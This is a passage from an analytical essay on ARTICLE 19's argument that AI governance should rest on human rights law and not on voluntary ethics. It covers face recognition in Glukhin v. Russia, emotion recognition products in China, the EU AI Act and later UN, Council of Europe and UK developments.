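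Even equal error rates do not guarantee an equal burden. If the software wrongly matches one person in 1,000 in every group and the police scan 100,000 people, it will produce about 100 false matches. In a district where 80% of residents belong to a minority, about 80 of those matches will involve members of that minority. If the minority makes up only 20% of the city, its members bear four times their share of the errors because of where the police put the cameras. Better software could remove the errors, but it would also let the police identify every demonstrator.

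An audit is still useful to a court, because a system that often misidentifies people is hard to defend as necessary, and FAT researchers know how to measure how often this happens. But ARTICLE 19 argues that passing an audit cannot settle whether the police should be scanning the crowd at all.

### *Glukhin v. Russia*

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights decided a demonstrator's case under the European Convention on Human Rights. Articles 8 and 10 of the Convention protect privacy and expression much as Articles 17 and 19 of the ICCPR do.

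On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The images didn't name him, but officers identified him in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him in the underground, and he said they told him that face recognition cameras had picked him out. Russian law let people demonstrate alone without giving notice unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was one and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

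Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. But the Russian government did not deny it and gave no other explanation of how the police had found him so fast. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used it twice, first to identify him from the Telegram images and then to locate him.

It then worked through the conditions for a lawful interference with privacy:

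- **Law.** Russian law allowed the police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", without limiting the situations or the people involved. The judges had "strong doubts" that this was precise enough, but did not rest their decision on it.
- **Aim.** They assumed that the police were trying to prevent crime.
- **Necessity.** Russia failed here. The judges considered face recognition particularly intrusive, and said that live use needs the highest level of justification. Glukhin had protested peacefully, and his offence was too minor to count as a crime in Russian law.

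The judges unanimously found violations of privacy and free expression. They added that using face recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect. Nobody disputed that the police had found the right man, so more accurate or fairer software would not have helped Russia's case. ARTICLE 19 had drawn this distinction four years earlier.

ARTICLE 19 also intervened in Glukhin's case. Its *Third-Party Intervention* (2022), signed by Barbora Bukovska, the organisation's senior director for law and policy, does not mention Marda. It addresses the law and leaves aside the facts of the case. ARTICLE 19 repeated its warning about chilling effects. It also argued that any use of biometric technology must pass a narrow test of necessity, and that people cannot seek a remedy unless they know that someone has processed their data. The judges summarised the intervention and agreed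 with much of it, but its influence is hard to isolate because they also reproduced a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that made similar points.

ARTICLE 19 calls the judgment groundbreaking in its statement *European Court of Human Rights*. The organisation had asked for a rule that states may never use face recognition indiscriminately in public spaces, but the judges expressly declined to decide whether the technology can be justified in general. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as treating face recognition as highly intrusive but not inherently contrary to fundamental rights. A government with detailed rules and strong safeguards might therefore win a future case, especially if it were pursuing a serious crime.

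Enforcement was a bigger problem. The judges awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had stopped communicating with them in March 2022 and left the Convention that September, but they still had jurisdiction because the events happened before it left. In June 2022, Russia had also passed a law against carrying out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022, which covered this one because it became final in October 2023. Glukhin won a ruling that Russia had violated his rights and owed him money, which no ethics board could have given him, but he had little prospect of collecting it. The judgment is likely to matter more in the countries that remain in the Convention, where national courts can follow it.

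### Are companies' human rights duties voluntary too?

Glukhin brought his case against a state. ARTICLE 19's argument would have been weaker in a complaint against the company that supplied the software, because for companies it relies on the UN Guiding Principles, which, like voluntary ethics, are not binding. In *Governance with teeth*, ARTICLE 19 says the human rights-based approach has "binding effect". Yet it first asks industry to affirm its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles, and a company could withdraw that promise as easily as Google withdrew its own.

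In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) concedes that, outside regional systems such as Europe's, international bodies can do little more than stigmatise offenders. She argues that national law informed by human rights is still better than a company's code. One of her examples is Nevsun, a Canadian mining company whose human rights policy incorporated the UN Guiding Principles. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour at its mine in Eritrea "remote". Eritrean workers who alleged torture were able to sue Nevsun in Canada because the Supreme Court of Canada allowed it in 2020, not because of the company's policy.

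Su's reply restores part of ARTICLE 19's case, because human rights law gives legislators and judges a basis for duties they can enforce against companies.

### Unclear rules and empty assessments

Even a company that wants to comply may not know what human rights law requires of it. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, examined 99 laws, guidelines and other initiatives that affect AI. She found no express reference to AI in the main sources of international human rights law, and little detail on what companies should do. The UN Guiding Principles are too general to give an AI developer much practical guidance. The binding instruments dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection, and largely left out rights such as health and education. *Glukhin* has since clarified the law on one police practice, but it offers little guidance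 to a developer of hiring software.

Lane nevertheless considers a human rights approach imperative because states have agreed on its standards, and because it offers guidance on competing rights and focuses on remedies. Su adds that ethical terms are no clearer than legal ones. She notes that fairness has at least 21 definitions in computer science, while courts and campaigners have spent years narrowing the legal meaning of equality and discrimination. But Lane also found that some ethics documents explain how to achieve transparency and accountability in more detail than human rights law does. ARTICLE 19 made a similar concession in 2019, writing that human rights advocates should learn the technical limits of AI and the trade-offs developers face, such as between fairness and accuracy.

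Companies may also adopt the language of rights and change little else. Su is particularly concerned about human rights impact assessments, in which a company or its consultants look for possible harms. Facebook commissioned an assessment of its operations in Myanmar after UN investigators found that it had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya. According to Su, the assessors concluded that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm. Two researchers, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, later found that the assessors had not adequately examined the most important effects of Facebook's product. Su warns that a company can use such assessments to defend itself against the people it has harmed, and that human rights law may then be as weak as an ethics code.

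This objection is directly relevant to ARTICLE 19, which calls for rigorous impact assessments and civil society participation at each stage. Gray, in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, points out that experts may prioritise harms that are immediate and easy to count, and that human rights specialists can be more useful as outside critics than as participants. Neither she nor Su would abandon assessments. Latonero and Agarwal also thought them worthwhile if they covered social as well as technical effects. The continuous auditing ARTICLE 19 demands would help only if the auditors were independent and someone had the power to act on their findings.

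### A minimum, but not justice

Marda took up a more basic objection in her signed introduction to Global Information Society Watch's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a collection that ARTICLE 19 published with two partners. She called human rights a "minimum requirement" for AI and quoted the historian Samuel Moyn, who considers them essential but "not enough". Moyn's concern is that rights are meant to secure enough for each person, which leaves much inequality untouched. Marda treated social justice as a separate way to judge AI, with its own institutions and methods, and did not try to refute him.

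Su applies this point to AI, noting that a person who sues the police over face recognition may win a privacy claim without affecting the surveillance economy that makes the technology so common. But Su also argues that courts sometimes require institutional change and that regulators can look beyond the individual. In 2021, for instance, Canadian privacy authorities found that the American company Clearview AI had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance by collecting their photographs. ARTICLE 19's own answer is that human rights law sets a minimum, and that human rights advocates should also take account of ethical goals that go beyond it.

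Marda also argued in her introduction that the design of AI is "profoundly political", because people choose which problem to solve, which data to use and who oversees the work. The three-part test does not fully capture this argument. Predictive policing software, for example, learns from records of past crime, which reflect where the police chose to look. Companies in the United States, and increasingly China, make most of these choices. Governments in poorer countries then receive the systems as pilot schemes or development projects, although people there had no part in the design and may have weaker legal protection. Marda warned against treating the "global South" as a single place with one set of needs.

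Paz Peña and Joana Varon describe such a system in the same volume. The government of the Argentine province of Salta worked with Microsoft on software to predict teenage pregnancy, using data on 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The governor said the software could identify, five or six years ahead, which girl was 86% "predestined" to become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that statistical errors had inflated the results and that the data could not support reliable predictions. Officials kept using the system anyway, and other provinces adopted it. A court could reject it under the necessity condition because it does not work. Marda would also ask who defined the problem so that the database held only girls, and that question would remain even if the predictions were accurate.

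Her argument also raises a difficulty for ARTICLE 19's claim that human rights are the most universal set of values available. Critics see human rights as a Western project, and Gray objects that professional advocates often speak for everyone else. Su replies that courts and local campaigners around the world have adapted these rights to their own circumstances. By contrast, a survey she cites found that African and Latin American countries were absent from the AI ethics guidelines it covered. She thinks human rights institutions can give people in those regions a say in the rules, which they rarely get when a company writes its own ethics code.

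## What did UN bodies and lawmakers take from the argument?

ARTICLE 19's clearest success at the UN came within months of its 2018 scoping paper, when David Kaye cited the paper four times in his August report on AI to the General Assembly. Later UN texts share much of ARTICLE 19's language, but it is harder to show that they took it from there. ARTICLE 19's most demanding proposal, a complete ban on emotion recognition, has become law only in part and only in the European Union.

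### What Kaye cited and what he recommended

Kaye used the scoping paper to support four points:

- **Note 4:** general AI is a "still-distant" capability.
- **Note 31:** consumer products often carry sensors that collect data on anyone nearby.
- **Note 33:** AI systems make decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives.
- **Note 46:** companies and governments should build human rights into their AI operations even while they are writing ethics codes.

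Only note 46 concerns the case against relying on ethics. In the same paragraph, Kaye wrote that ethics is "not a replacement for human rights", which bind every state by law. He attached the note to the next sentence, and he cited Ben Wagner for the claim that enthusiasm for ethics often implies resistance to regulation. Kaye clearly agreed with ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, but the notes do not show that they persuaded him. He cited a Council of Europe study of algorithms and human rights twice as often. Through note 4, the scoping paper's forecast about general AI, the part that has aged worst, also entered a UN document.

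Kaye's recommendations were more specific than those in the scoping paper. He wanted governments to consult the public and assess the effect on human rights before they buy an AI system, then have outside experts audit it regularly. He wanted companies to tell people when AI selects or moderates what they see, publish figures on how often users contest a removal and win, and have humans review complaints. Kaye was wary of a single comprehensive AI law, which he thought might be too strict or too lax for such a changeable field. He preferred rules for particular sectors and better use of existing data protection law, and he did not propose banning any kind of AI.

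Kaye took seriously the objection that audits could expose trade secrets. He suggested that a company could deposit its algorithm with an expert who promises confidentiality, or let a regulator inspect it in private, as regulators in Australia and New Zealand do with gambling machines. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a program has some property without revealing the program. That works only for properties that someone can define exactly. An engineer could try to prove that a filter applies the same rule to every user, but not that it removes only speech a state may lawfully restrict, because that depends on context and how a judge views it.

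### The House of Lords chose ethics

ARTICLE 19 had less success with the House of Lords AI committee. In its evidence of September 2017, it asked that all AI be required, at a minimum, to comply with international human rights standards. It wanted the government to guarantee a remedy for people whose rights an AI-based decision had infringed, including when a platform removed their posts under its own rules. It also warned that the GDPR's right to challenge automated decisions had wide exceptions, such as for decisions a person had explicitly consented to.

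At that time ARTICLE 19 called for "a shared ethical framework" with human rights as its foundation. The Lords committee took up the call for ethics but largely left out human rights. Its 2018 report advised Britain to put ethics at the centre of AI's development, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*. The committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, wanted the country to lead the world in developing AI ethically.

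Kaye found it "concerning" that the 200-page report, by his account, never mentioned human rights. The peers did propose, as one of five principles for a national AI code, that nobody should use AI to diminish people's data rights or privacy. But the code would be voluntary, whereas ARTICLE 19 had asked for an enforceable standard.

### Submissions to the UN

ARTICLE 19's earliest relevant UN submission was about online content, the subject of Kaye's other 2018 report, which went to the Human Rights Council. In its *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression*, ARTICLE 19 said companies should challenge government orders that breach international standards and refuse informal requests to delete posts under their terms of service. It also said they should notify users of a removal, give reasons, let users contest it and, at the very least, provide an email address for complaints.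 ARTICLE 19 asked for human oversight of automated decisions and for limits on court orders that make a search engine hide a page worldwide.

Kaye's report to the Council made a similar argument. He told companies to base their content rules on human rights law, and told states not to make platforms monitor or filter posts in advance. Several of ARTICLE 19's requests also appear in his AI report, including human review and publishing removal figures. The match is close, but other groups were asking for the same things, and Kaye did not credit these recommendations to ARTICLE 19.

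In September 2021 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went further, calling for a pause in the sale and use of AI systems that threaten human rights until adequate safeguards existed. ARTICLE 19 was by then asking for permanent bans on some technologies, and it took that demand into two UN processes in 2023.

ARTICLE 19's *submission to the Global Digital Compact's Open Consultation* concerned an agreement on digital policy that governments were about to negotiate. The submission covered topics from rural internet access to disinformation, and its "absolute core principle" was that people have the same rights online as offline. On AI, ARTICLE 19 asked states to ban emotion recognition altogether, including its design and export. For other AI systems, it wanted clear red lines, a way to appeal, and human rights checks when governments buy or export the technology.

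When governments adopted the Compact in September 2024, they committed to protecting human rights online, said they would refrain from internet shutdowns, and called on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence. ARTICLE 19 had asked for all of this. However, the Human Rights Council had already endorsed protecting human rights online in 2012, so the inclusion of that principle shows little about ARTICLE 19's influence. The Compact does not include a ban on emotion recognition, which was the request that would have changed most.

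The other process was the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* set out ten points. Several developed the 2018 agenda by calling for public registers of high-risk systems, published impact assessments before anyone uses those systems, and a right to complain and obtain a remedy. Others covered journalism, which the scoping paper had treated mainly as content that platforms rank. ARTICLE 19 wanted newsrooms to regulate their own use of AI, and feared that governments would use the technology as a pretext to control the press. It also asked the experts to collect and share ethics codes, which suggests that it still saw some use for them.

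The tenth point would fully ban remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and software that sorts people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity. This is hard to reconcile with the second point, which would allow surveillance, including biometric surveillance, of a person under reasonable suspicion. Suppose police use street cameras to search for one named murder suspect. The tenth point prohibits the search, even though the second seems to permit it if the law contains proper safeguards.

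In its final report, in September 2024, the Advisory Body said that AI governance should be based on the UN Charter and international human rights law. Its seven recommendations were mostly for new institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, and none would ban a type of AI. In both processes, ARTICLE 19 got the legal basis it wanted, but not the bans it thought that basis required.

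### Selling emotion recognition in China

ARTICLE 19 had made the case for such a prohibition two years earlier in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of China's market for software marketed as able to infer feelings from faces, voices or body signals. Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* names Marda as a co-author of the study, which lists her and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, as its contacts.

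The researchers began with two Chinese academic databases and a company directory, which listed 19 firms working on emotion recognition. They picked the eight whose products fitted their three chosen fields of public security, driving and education. Articles about those eight led them to 19 more, making 27 in all. They then searched news sites and company websites for products, customers and trials. These sources are good evidence of what firms were selling and to whom, but weaker evidence of how the products performed. Some of the firms may already have closed, and marketing departments tend to exaggerate.

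In public security, companies sold the software for spotting suspicious people in crowds, watching them more closely and questioning them. According to a local news story, police at Yiwu railway station used one firm's system to catch 153 "criminals" in a year, though the offence the story highlighted was carrying two identity cards. Another firm, Miaodong, said the accuracy of its interrogation software rose from 50% to 80% after police gave it recordings of past interrogations. Two researchers at a police college proposed using facial expressions at border checks to find "Tibetan independence elements", which would mean screening people for their political opinions.

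Even an 80% accurate system would be a poor way to screen a crowd. If 100,000 passengers pass through a station and ten of them are planning a crime, a system that judges 80% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent correctly would flag eight of the ten, along with 19,998 innocent people. Police would have to stop about 2,500 passengers for each one planning a crime, so a government would struggle to show that the scanning was necessary and proportionate.

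Carmakers combined emotion recognition with tiredness detection. When a Great Wall Motors car classified a reporter as angry, it played more up-tempo music. The insurer Ping An had a more consequential use in mind, reading drivers' expressions to predict how risky they are. Researchers at a highway institute proposed scanning faces at toll booths for people likely to evade payment and sharing the results with the police, but there was no sign that anyone had tried it.

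By December 2017, at least seven schools had a system from Hanwang Education that recorded how much of each lesson pupils spent on five kinds of behaviour and compared each pupil with the class average. The system rated one pupil as focused for 94% of an English class but gave a low score for participation because the pupil had answered only one of the teacher's questions in a week. Students who commented on such systems mostly expressed distrust, anxiety or indifference. Academic papers also proposed monitoring teachers, including with an alarm that would sound if a teacher's voice lacked warmth.

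Marda wanted readers to see the problem as wider than China. In a story carried by the Taipei Times (2021), she said that cities that already had cameras could add emotion recognition cheaply. ARTICLE 19 found little immediate interest in exports, but it feared that Chinese companies would write their assumptions into international technical standards, as they had begun to do with face recognition. It wanted campaigners to act before that happened.

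### Why ARTICLE 19 asked for a ban

Most of these products rest on Basic Emotion Theory, which grew out of the psychologist Paul Ekman's research in the 1960s. The theory holds that people everywhere have the same few distinct emotions and show them with the same facial expressions. ARTICLE 19 cites a review of 1,000 papers, which found that too little is known about how faces express emotion to support important decisions. Another analysis covered six emotions, including anger and fear, and found that each was only weakly linked to its supposed expression. People also smile when they are sad and keep a straight face when they are furious.

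ARTICLE 19 could have stopped there and asked for better science, but its objection has a second part. In its summary of the report, ARTICLE 19 contends that the technology would violate several rights:

- **Privacy**, because it depends on collecting intimate data from large numbers of people, often without their knowledge.
- **Expression**, because people who know that a machine is judging their faces will try to look acceptable. ARTICLE 19 adds that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express oneself.
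- **Silence under questioning**, because Article 14 of the ICCPR protects defendants from having to testify against themselves, and police could treat a detected emotion as a sign of guilt.
- **Equality**, because some people find border and security checks more stressful than others do, and the software may mark them as suspicious.

The report adds the right to protest. ARTICLE 19 argues that safeguards would not be enough because these harms come from the technology's purpose, not just from careless use. It therefore wants states to ban the design, development, sale, use and export of emotion recognition. Global Government Forum reported that Marda told Politico the technology had no ethical uses.

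The case for a ban is strongest for police and schools. People there usually cannot refuse, the consequences can be serious, and weak science makes the necessity condition almost impossible to meet. A ban on every use needs more support. A driver who chooses a car that changes the music when she frowns loses some privacy, but it is hard to see how this violates her right to protest or to remain silent. The scientific objection would also weaken if accuracy improved, and ARTICLE 19 would then have to rely on the claim that nobody should infer people's feelings, even correctly.

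The argument also faces legal difficulties. China had signed the ICCPR in 1998 but had not ratified it when ARTICLE 19 published the report, so the treaty's guarantees did not fully bind the government responsible for the most serious uses. Even where the treaty is fully binding, the argument about the right to silence is uncertain. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood samples. A court might put heart rate in the same category, but a machine-generated finding that a suspect feels guilty is much closer to a confession than a blood sample is.

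ARTICLE 19's proposed ban would also cover "conception" and, in its advice to campaigners, testing. That could make it harder for scientists to study whether the products work, even though much of ARTICLE 19's case depends on such research. Publishing research is a form of expression, so a ban broad enough to stop it would itself have to pass the three-part test. A ban on only sale and use would avoid most of this problem.

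### The European Union's narrower ban

The EU's AI Act, which governments and the European Parliament agreed after ARTICLE 19's report, bans only some of what the organisation wanted to stop. Since February 2025 it has prohibited the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which means that companies may sell it if they meet requirements on matters such as documentation and human oversight. For the three fields that ARTICLE 19 studied in China, the results differ sharply:

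| Use | ARTICLE 19's position | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police questioning a suspect | Ban | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| A car detecting its driver's anger | Ban | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| A school inferring pupils' boredom or anxiety | Ban | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

The Act does not treat tiredness or pain as an emotion, so a system that only warns a sleepy driver falls outside these rules. The Chinese companies' marketing had blurred this sensible distinction. The Act's treatment of the police is harder to defend on human rights grounds, because an interrogator who misreads a suspect's face may help to put him in prison, a more serious harm than the promotion a worker may miss if her employer misreads hers. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control as well, but the final law left those bans out.

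ARTICLE 19 may have had some influence on the ban, since it took part in a coalition that lobbied over the Act and had published its case for a ban three months before the European Commission proposed the law. But the EU's own data protection authorities, whose advice had official standing, also called for a general prohibition in 2021, with exceptions for purposes such as health. Nothing in the wording of the final ban points to ARTICLE 19 in particular.

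### AI and human rights law in 2026

The Council of Europe has gone furthest in putting the general argument into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. Signing alone did not bind them, and the convention needed five ratifications to take effect. It requires its members to keep AI consistent with human rights and to provide remedies, so it has the legal force that ARTICLE 19 found missing from ethics codes. It is weaker on companies, because each member can choose to apply the obligations to them directly or deal with them by other means. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. They must consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but the convention does not name any.

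The UN's Global Digital Compact led to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ARTICLE 19 addressed in its 2026 consultation statement. The Dialogue gives the organisation another place to argue that AI policy should be based on human rights, but like the forums ARTICLE 19 joined before 2018, it has no power to enforce those rights.

In Britain, the neglect of human rights that Kaye criticised has given way to a position much closer to ARTICLE 19's. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", and objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI Bill, a dedicated regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an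 adequate approach, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the bans the committee wants include one on inferring emotions. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty of due diligence, which would make part of the UN Guiding Principles, now only an expectation of companies, legally binding in Britain. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, so the resemblance between its proposals and ARTICLE 19's is not enough to show where the ideas came from. Ministers had two months to respond and were free to reject the committee's proposals.
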